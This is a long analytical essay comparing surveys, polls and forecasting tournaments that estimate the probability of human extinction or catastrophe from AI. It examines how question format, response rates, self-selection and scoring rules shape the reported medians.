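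She points out that a person whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. Rounding therefore does not explain the median of 5%. Her argument does not rule out that people use 5% as a figure of speech, because someone who does so never had 0.0001% in mind and is not rounding. The graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause and later a median of 1 in 15 million, so some of them almost certainly typed 5% or more and then gave a tiny number.

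She also asks, if 5% means less than 1%, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? She argues that it would be odd if everyone who gave a high answer were trying to express a minuscule probability. She thinks it would be just as odd if the high answers were sincere and the 5% answers were not, because then many researchers would believe in a risk above 10% and hardly any in one around 5%.

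The first half of this argument succeeds. About 47% of respondents to the general question in 2023 gave at least 10%, and careless wording does not make it likely that most of them consider the risk negligible. The second half is weaker. If the 47% meant what they said and the other 53% all meant one in a million, the true median would be one in a million, even though nearly half of the respondents saw a serious danger. Such a split is less strange than Grace suggests, since opinion on AI risk is polarised. In a later project by Karger's institute, two groups chosen for their opposing views put the risk at 25% and 0.1%.

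Still, the assumption about the 53% is extreme. It requires that nearly everyone who typed 1%, 2%, 3% or 5% was off by a factor of thousands, while the people who typed 10% were not. In December 2024, 51% of the answers to the three extinction questions were 10% or higher, so the median would be tiny only if at least a few of the 10% answers were also not meant literally.

Grace also replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed Karger's effect only once, and that it is extreme and surprising. She adds, correctly, that even if the effect were common among people with quantitative training, this would not show that the lower answers are more reliable. The follow-up with the shortened list supports her point, because people who move to whatever number is lowest are not reporting a precise belief. But that one observation is also the only evidence about this format. Without a test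 on AI researchers, the lack of replications leaves it uncertain whether their answers would hold steady.

Finally, Grace expects that if seeing examples of rare events really led people to settle on much lower numbers, researchers who think a lot about AI would already have come across such examples and lowered their estimates. But in the 2023 answers, researchers who had thought more about the subject tended to give somewhat higher probabilities.

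But worry may lead people to think about AI, and researchers who once concluded that the risk was one in a million may have stopped thinking about it. Thinking about AI is also different from comparing its risk with that of lightning. The result still counts against the simpler claim that people say 5% only when they are unprepared for the question.

Superforecasters, who use small probabilities all the time, provide better evidence for her side. In the tournament, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. They evidently felt free to use fractions of a percent, but their median was about 100,000 times higher than the graduates' 1 in 30 million. Karger's team did not show them the examples, though, so this did not test the format.

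Together, the replies make it unlikely that the researchers' median would fall to one in millions under a fair format, but they don't rule out a tenfold fall. AI Impacts could test this cheaply by letting some respondents choose a range first (above 10%, 1% to 10%, 0.1% to 1%, and so on) and give an exact number afterwards. Ranges can also bias answers, since respondents may favour the middle of the list, so the team would have to vary the number of ranges as well.

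### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object less to the survey than to governments using any such number. They grant that evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but they argue that governments must still set priorities, and point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion.

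Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that putting a number on the chance of extinction by AI makes a feeling look more precise than it is. They consider three possible sources of a trustworthy probability. The first is past frequency, which insurers use when they estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier drivers. There is no comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. The second is a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's orbit, and no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment. A forecaster's judgment can earn trust through a long record of checked predictions, but no one can have a record of predicting human extinction, and skill at forecasting next year's elections may not carry over.

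Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, the information needed to check others was hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

In a reply to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote that Tetlock's forecasting programme, which made superforecasters famous, aimed to help intelligence analysts make better judgments. This required questions that would soon have an answer, and the programme never aimed to estimate the probability of extreme events. They described Taleb's approach as complementary, because it accepts many false alarms in order not to miss a threat to the whole system.

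Some evidence suggests that people can handle small probabilities when they get feedback. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to measure how much accuracy is lost when exact numbers are rounded into broad categories. Jeffrey Friedman, one of its authors, said in an article by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities, and that the difference between a 5% and a 2% chance can matter a great deal for policy.

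This weakens the claim that people cannot think about small numbers at all. However, the tournament's participants practised on questions whose answers soon became known, and hundreds of thousands of forecasts include enough 2% probabilities to check their accuracy. No tournament could show whether a person is right to say 0.001% rather than 0.000001%. Morris also describes a problem that practice may not fix. People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks them to think about it, and then they overestimate its probability. If so, asking about extinction in a survey may itself raise the probabilities people give.

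Morris mentions an argument from advocates of the precautionary principle, the rule that society should guard against grave harms even when the evidence is uncertain. They say that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. Stan Pinsent objected in a comment that people who rarely think about such tiny chances are much more likely to overstate them than to understate them. The graduates' first answers fit his view if their second answers were nearer the truth, but nobody knows whether they were.

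Karger responds to the charge of unreliability by arguing that people who debate AI policy already rely on probabilities, usually without stating them. Lawmakers who hold hearings on extinction risk are assuming that it is large enough to deserve their time. Published estimates at least let others see where such assumptions differ. He accepts part of the criticism, and advises anyone who uses these numbers in a calculation to widen the margin of error, since the format may have produced some of the result.

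Grace similarly replies that every decision to rush or restrict a technology is a bet on the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever has to decide. More modestly, she says the survey disproves the frequent claim that no one who works in AI is worried about extinction. She thinks the right response to the numbers is often to analyze the dangers they point to urgently and more carefully, rather than to act on the exact figures.

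That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since neither side would base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%. The two sides disagree about whether a rough number is a useful or misleading warning.

A poll can correctly count the people who believe in ghosts, whether or not ghosts exist, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument affects the survey itself only if the researchers have no stable opinion to measure. The one-in-X experiment suggests that the graduates' numbers were not stable opinions, but that their view that AI made up about half of the total risk was. Language models do not provide an independent check on the researchers, since those that Kauk questioned in November 2026 gave a median of about 10%, which probably reflects published polls.

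## Surveys that drew other samples of AI researchers

If AI Impacts' recruitment or question wording produced the 5% median, surveys that used different methods should get a different number. In 2019 another team asked authors from two of the same conferences the long-run impact question and got a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Most later surveys asked something else, such as whether an AI catastrophe is plausible or which danger worries researchers most, and their answers don't give a median probability without further assumptions.

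Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind different views of existential risk. The largest of these surveys, from University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 questionnaires. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds.

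News organisations ran two smaller polls in 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes one by the online publication Cybernews. *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, from the Swedish news service Omni, summarises the other, by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

A dash in the table marks a missing figure. The last row describes a lecture audience, not a sample of researchers.

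| Survey | Date of answers | People approached | People who answered | Question about catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019, some in March 2020 | 2,652 authors at ICML and NeurIPS 2018, plus 352 respondents from 2016 | 524 (20%) and 84 (24%); 373 answered this question | Probability that the long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 2%, mean 7% |
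| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* | 2022 | Target group of 6,323 NLP researchers | 327 (5%) | Is an AI catastrophe on the level of all-out nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090, mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 (10%) | Agreement with nine statements about AI | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 7,595 began (8%); 4,260 analysed (4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
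| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | – | 272 | Probability that each of 24 risks causes, for example, over a million deaths or a $100 billion loss by late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 risks |
| Cybernews poll, in Playtech | October 2026 | – | 103 | How plausible is it that self-improving AI will be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat |
| Svenska Dagbladet poll, in Omni | 2026 | – | 50 | Risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80% |
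| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | March 2026 | About 180 in the audience | 129 before the talk; 89 both before and after | The general question, altered | Median in the 40–60% range |

### The long-run impact question in 2019

Zhang and colleagues took the long-run impact question almost word for word from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and also contacted everyone who had answered that survey. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, while AI Impacts got a median of 5% both before their survey, in 2016, and after it, in 2022 and 2023.

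Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had written up the 2016 survey with Katja Grace before they worked on the new paper, and Grace commented on the new paper. A shared belief that AI is dangerous could have influenced both surveys, but it would not explain the second survey's lower number.

The drop from 2016 may look larger than it was because answers cluster at round numbers. The median could have fallen that far if the share of people answering 5% or more had gone from 51% in 2016 to 49% in 2019. The team also scored each respondent's outlook from +2 (certain of an extremely good outcome) to −2 (certain of an extremely bad one). The typical score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The average score of the 68 people who answered in both years hardly changed.

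Chance is a poorer explanation for the difference from 2023, when 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, compared with at most 50% in 2019. The gap is nearly three standard errors. For nonresponse alone to explain it, the response rate of worried researchers relative to the others would have to have been about 1.4 times as high in 2023 as in 2019. A change of that size is possible, but some researchers will also have changed their minds during the four years of AI progress between the surveys.

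The newly invited authors also read a less demanding definition of the machines. In 2019 the machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the AI Impacts definition requires them to do every task better and more cheaply. Weaker machines may have seemed less dangerous. The people from 2016 read the AI Impacts definition again and were slightly less optimistic than the newcomers, by 0.15 points on the score (1.5 standard errors). Since the team did not assign the definitions at random, this gap could also come from differences between the two groups.

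The share of invited people who answered this question was lower than the 20% response rate. At least 68 of the 373 answers came from the 2016 group, so at most 305 of the 2,652 newly invited authors (less than 12%) answered it. Respondents could skip questions. A technical error had also left some questions out of some questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. People who missed a question because of the error are unlikely to hold unusual opinions, but people who chose to skip a question about human extinction might.

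Zhang and colleagues also looked up 446 people who had not replied. Doctoral students made up a third of the respondents and a fifth of the nonrespondents, and the respondents' work was cited less. The team saw no evidence of serious response bias, but their check, like the one AI Impacts ran in 2023, has the weakness of comparing careers and not opinions.

A median of 2% is easier to explain by partition dependence than a median of 5%. If partition dependence moved answers only a tenth of the way toward an even five-way split, a researcher whose considered probability was zero would answer 2%, and heaping in the 2023 answers makes it hard to rule out an effect that small. The 2019 survey therefore supports a median of a few percent if researchers meant their answers literally, but it doesn't establish that they did.

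### Statements to agree or disagree with

Critics' best result comes from the NLP survey, in which 36% of respondents in 2022 agreed that AI could plausibly produce a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. Respondents could have taken "plausibly" to mean any chance above 1%, or only a chance of about 10% or more. On the first reading, the other 64% put the chance at 1% or lower, so the median for the field would be no higher than 1%. On the second, the result is what one would expect from the AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

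The questions also cover different events. The NLP question covers more than extinction or permanent disempowerment, because an all-out nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. But it is limited to events before the end of the century, while the general question has no deadline.

Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among members of underrepresented minorities (53%). *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests that, because AI already harms these groups disproportionately, they may doubt that people will manage dangerous technology well. In the AI Impacts data, however, women had less extreme expectations than men. Some NLP researchers may therefore have been thinking of a different kind of catastrophe, one that grows out of present abuses.

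Weighting the answers by gender would barely change the overall result. If a quarter of the respondents were women, about 33% of the others must have agreed, and raising women's share to 35% would lift the overall figure from 36% to 37%. Weighting cannot correct for the larger problem that 95% of the target group did not answer.

Field's sample was much smaller and less systematic. Most of the people he emailed were NeurIPS authors, but he also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. AI Impacts avoids recruiting through acquaintances because they tend to share the researcher's interests.

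The safety researchers hardly affected the main result in this survey. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the safety researchers averaged 4.71, the academics 3.95 and the whole sample 3.92. Leaving out the safety researchers would have a larger effect on the average for the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but would only raise it from 3.13 to about 3.3.

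Agreement with such statements is weak evidence of the probabilities researchers assign. While 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two answers can be consistent, since a researcher who puts the risk at 2% may think it deserves attention and also think that headlines about 10% exaggerate it.

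Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety, and concluded that AI safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. As with the similar pattern in the AI Impacts answers, it could also be that people who worry less about AI learn less about AI safety.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey of this kind favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. This is very probably the Cybernews poll, which matches in date and subject. Playtech reports that nearly 40% of the 103 people in that poll wanted to slow development, which is consistent with Sandle's figure if more than a tenth wanted to stop it.

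In its question about danger, Cybernews asked respondents to rate how plausible it was, rather than how probable, that AI systems that improve themselves, each version helping to build a better one, would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 7.8% found this not at all plausible. But the question was about risk, not catastrophe, so someone who expects such systems to carry a 5% chance of disaster could call it "very plausible" that they will be a major risk.

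Another Cybernews question resembles the long-run impact question, except that each person chose one outcome. For the long run, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is close to AI Impacts' 2023 mean of 9% for "extremely bad" only by coincidence, because the first is a share of respondents and the second is an average probability. If all 103 people had put the chance of the worst outcome at 9%, none of them would have chosen it as the one they expected. The ten who did choose it must have thought it likelier than a good outcome, and their number doesn't measure how large the typical respondent thinks the risk is.

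The poll's respondents had written peer-reviewed papers and preprints, so they were much like the AI Impacts sample. But there were only 103 of them, so a share such as the 30% who answered "very plausible" has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, not counting any bias from who chose to take part.

### The one thing that worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues used the broadest sampling frame of any of these surveys. They collected 43,325 AI preprints from between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The list included people who build AI, scientists from other fields who use it, and social scientists who study it. The team sent two reminders and offered no payment.

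Critics of either survey can choose a response rate that suits their argument, because the published rates are calculated differently. In defending its methods, AI Impacts compares its 15% in 2023 with 4% for the London survey. The 4% figure includes only the 4,260 questionnaires that the London team analysed, after it had dropped about a fifth of the finished ones. The 15% figure includes everyone who answered at least one question. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey, which includes everyone who began. Measured by finished questionnaires for every email sent, the rates are 5% for the London survey and 13% for AI Impacts, a difference of 2.5 times rather than almost four.

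The London team asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. It received 3,718 answers and sorted each by hand into up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article about the survey for general readers, titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

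The question cannot support that conclusion, because even the most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of answers. Privacy appeared in 4.0%. Misinformation appeared in 8.8%, although 83% of AI Impacts respondents in December 2024 thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers can be seriously concerned about one danger and still name another when they can give only one answer.

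The 3.4% also undercounts the people who fear the kind of outcome that AI Impacts describes. The London team put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Together the three make up at most 8.4%, and less if the team gave some answers two of these labels. Not all of these answers belong in the total. One answer under alignment and control was about people making important decisions with AI systems whose goals they have not checked, which is far less severe than extinction.

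Nobody can work out a median probability from this question, as two hypothetical fields of 100 researchers illustrate. In the first, everyone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but they all answer the open question with misinformation because they think it is already doing damage. No one names extinction, though the median is 5%. In the second, three researchers put the chance at 90% and the other 97 put it at zero, so 3% name extinction and the median is zero. The London result is compatible with either field, or with anything between them.

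People choose a main worry based on how likely and how bad a danger is, how near it is, how often they meet it in their work, and whether they feel they can do anything about it. A question about probability covers only likelihood, so the same person can honestly give very different answers to the two kinds of question.

Open questions miss dangers that people would take seriously if reminded of them, while closed questions may suggest dangers that people would never have thought of. Thomas Dietterich, the critic who declined the AI Impacts survey, suspected the second problem. The London result gives him some support, because it shows that extinction is not among the first things most researchers think of. Many people who typed 5% in the AI Impacts survey had probably not formed a number before they read the question.

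Researchers' expectations about AI influence which worry they name. Of the London respondents, 51% thought that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for machines with human-like general ability, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who did not. This difference in expectations would also affect any survey about extinction, since people who don't expect such machines have little reason to fear them.

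O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to surveys like AI Impacts'. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction assumes they have special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Drawing on the sociology of technology, they expect the people closest to a technology to be less sure about it than people one step removed.

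They are right that an answer of 5% does not reveal whether the person is confident or guessing. The objection about division is weaker, since the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, which makes the disagreement visible. The open question also leaves out information, because a researcher who sees both great promise and great danger must pick one danger. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, according to the London paper.

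The London respondents' optimism does not contradict the AI Impacts results either. Among them, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone who assigns a 60% probability to good outcomes and 5% to an extremely bad one would be in the majority in both surveys.

Researchers express much more worry in long conversations than in one-line answers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI systems that could take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Most participants saw serious risks in this, and many called it the main driver of AI risk. In 18 of the transcripts, participants said it would amplify every other risk from AI. Only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself this way. However, an interview about one danger strongly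 prompts people to express concern about it, and those who agree to such an interview are likely to find the subject important.

### Probabilities for lesser catastrophes

Saeri and colleagues did ask for probabilities, in late 2025, after the last AI Impacts wave. Their 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to AI-enabled weapons, and for each one spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The highest mean probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or cyberattack. When the experts assumed that organisations would take practical precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was still above 5% for all 24 risks.

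These numbers are far higher than the AI Impacts medians, and the lower threshold explains much of the difference. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is less than the damage done by Hurricane Katrina. An expert could therefore expect a "catastrophe" from AI fraud or a large cyberattack without thinking humanity was in danger. The thresholds for harms that are hard to count were vaguer, and Saeri and colleagues note that one of them, a permanent authoritarian regime, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

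Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options offered, may also have inflated the answers. There were five levels of harm, so an even split would put 20% on catastrophe. A panel that gave that split a quarter of the weight would put at least 5% on catastrophe for every risk, so the finding that all 24 risks exceed 5% may partly reflect the format. The ranking of the risks is more trustworthy than the probabilities themselves, since the bias would apply equally to all 24.

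It is also unclear how the probabilities combine. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap. As the paper says, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the total would be no higher than 21.5%. The published figures don't show whether the panel believed either of these totals or something in between.

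Delphi panels also select strongly for interest. Rating 24 risks over three rounds takes far more commitment than a 16-minute questionnaire, and many participants later coauthored the paper. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. They chose 10% only as a reference level and say small changes to definitions could move individual risks across it.

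The Svenska Dagbladet poll used a definition much closer to that of AI Impacts. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. The most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

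Three people out of 50 have almost no influence on a median, but at about 70% each they would add 4 points to the mean. A newspaper that leads with those three gives its readers an even more pessimistic picture than the mean would. Omni also mentions a group who said that far too little is known to make an estimate, and this group is more useful for judging the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts respondents had no box for that answer. They could skip the question, but only about 5% did, and some of the others may have typed a number to finish the survey.

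### Who counts as an expert, and who turns up

How researchers define an expert can change even simple results. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of AI experts in a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2025. The surveys sampled different groups at different times, so it is unclear how much of the 23-point gap comes from the definition. The public was also less favourable in the newer survey, at 10% against 17%, which suggests that part of the gap reflects a general change of mood or a difference in method.

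*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how high the probabilities can be when people choose to attend because of the subject. It surveyed the audience at a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who is one of the paper's two authors, was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Audience members answered a version of the general question on their phones before he spoke. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 57% had given a probability of 40% or more beforehand.

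About 72% of the audience answered the first questionnaire, which is above the 70% response rate threshold proposed by lilly, the sceptical commenter on Grace's survey. The bias arose earlier, when people decided whether to come. If one in five people in the wider community would have given a probability of 40% or more, they must have been about five times as likely to attend and answer as everyone else to make up 57% of the audience.

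Another question on the same questionnaire gives a better idea of how strong this selection was. In the audience, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. If the audience had come from a population like the voters, people who agreed would have been nearly six times as likely to be there as people who did not. If it had come from one like the undergraduates, they would have been about twenty times as likely. The audience came from a different population, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and opinion may have shifted by 2026. The wording was the same in all three surveys, so it cannot explain the gap.

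Other differences also matter for the probability question. The organisers told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference, which removes one of the main ways a catastrophe might be avoided. They also replaced the empty answer box with seven ranges, the first covering everything under 5% and the middle one covering 40% to 60%. The audience's median fell in the middle range, which is also where someone who had no idea might have placed their answer. Few of the 89 resembled the people AI Impacts surveys, as only eight were faculty or academic researchers and about half worked outside universities.

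Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean was 50.5%, 34 points above the 2023 mean of 16.2% among AI researchers. The talk and the discussion afterwards raised the audience's mean by much less, to 56.9%, and 61% of the participants did not change their answer.

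## Forecasting tournaments and repeated expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the one-in-X experiment, also asks people for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it recruits them individually, pays them and gives them far more time than the Harvard audience, who answered on their phones in a few minutes. It held a large tournament in 2022 and has surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

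### Defined events, time and rewards

Most people finished the AI Impacts questionnaire in about 16 minutes, whereas the tournament lasted from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone, then compared notes with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the design rewarded both accurate predictions and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

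The institute defined its events so that an outsider could, in principle, check whether they had happened, and participants did not have to interpret a term like "severe disempowerment". They forecast extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a lesser catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

Precise definitions reduce the wording problem. Time and discussion should also make small probabilities more stable, because a participant who has to defend 5% to a teammate may notice that they didn't mean it literally. But participants still stated their forecasts in percent, so any effect of that format remained.

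Rewards for accuracy help less than one might expect. The Brier score, a common rule for scoring forecasts, charges a forecaster the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a person believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, so a dishonest report raises the expected penalty by (r − p)². For someone who believes 41% and says 50%, the increase is 0.0081. For someone who believes 0.1% and says 1%, it is 0.000081, a hundred times less, although the reported probability is ten times what they believe. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, raised this problem of weak incentives at tiny probabilities.

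Forecasters cannot be paid for accuracy on extinction by 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. To earn the reward, participants must take each other's reasoning seriously, but the method measures how well they know others' opinions, and a group can agree on a wrong number.

Self-selection is stronger here than in ordinary surveys, because people must commit to weeks of work on a subject they know beforehand. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the notice that recruited volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentioned existential risk and AI, and its sign-up form included questions about people's views on existential risk.

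### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and it offered places to those with the most relevant expertise. The final group of 169 included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts worked on AI. Another 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the rest specialised in biological, nuclear or climate risk.

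The way the institute recruited its experts affected the makeup of the sample. According to the tournament report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants also dropped out during the four months. There were at most 32 AI experts, so a few departures could move their median. Even without dropouts, chance in who joined could have put the median anywhere between about the 33rd and 67th percentile of a larger group's answers.

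The general existential risk experts gave the highest median for extinction from AI by 2100, at 4.75%. They chose to study threats to humanity for a living, so they are very likely more worried than AI researchers as a whole.

Changing the defined event had a large effect. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, four to six times each group's median for extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, answers to the general and loss-of-control questions differed by a factor of two at most. Confusing catastrophe with extinction therefore causes a larger error than AI Impacts' small wording changes did.

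Experts were also more pessimistic about other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that their median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%. Part of the difference over AI may therefore arise because people who study disasters tend to expect them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation when they face little risk of being embarrassed by later events. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not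 about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

That last finding is relevant to self-selection, because people who think their worry is common have less reason to doubt a survey full of worried people. But the explanation also applies to sceptics, since nothing that happened during the tournament could have shown a forecast of 0.01% to be wrong.

### Pairing worried forecasters with sceptics

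The institute's next project deliberately brought together people who disagreed about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put 11 concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, in discussion with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. They defined this as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

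The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. We cannot infer from these medians what AI researchers in general believe, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement.

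Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about the longer term. One of the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point out of 20, so the two groups could still disagree after years of seeing the same events. The 1 point is an average over the possible answers. For example, if a finding has a 10% chance of turning up and would bring the groups 10 points closer, and its absence would change nothing, the expected narrowing is 1 point.

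The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing major population declines, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Although the sceptics gave only 0.12% to an existential catastrophe this century, they did not dismiss the dangers of AI altogether. The two groups disagreed mostly about how soon a disaster would happen and how complete it would be.

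One reader who expects AI systems to take over objected that the narrow definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophe he foresaw, because machines could take power without the economy or the population collapsing. The tournament's definition of extinction has the same limit, which is one reason not to treat the institute's numbers as corrected versions of the AI Impacts figures. Josh Rosenberg (2025) reported the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*.

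### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute recruited experts differently for its newer project, a panel of 339 who answer surveys about once a month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It sought out people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, prominent economists and influential policy researchers. This gives people who volunteer because they worry about AI less influence over the sample than an open call does, although invitees can still decline.

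Open Philanthropy helped fund the panel, as it did the AI Impacts survey, but the co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of extinction probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Narayanan advises the panel and finds it extremely valuable, but that they still object to extinction probabilities.

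The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their written reasons averaged 92 words.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, about 82% of the expert panel, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Nonresponse within the expert panel is therefore a small problem. Even if all the missing experts had been on the same side of the median, the full panel's median would lie between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the answers received.

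A larger problem for measuring AI researchers' opinions is that most of the panel are not AI researchers. Computer scientists were 63 of the 277 experts in that wave, fewer than the 97 research staff from policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the types of expert, but they compared forecasts about progress and adoption, not catastrophes.

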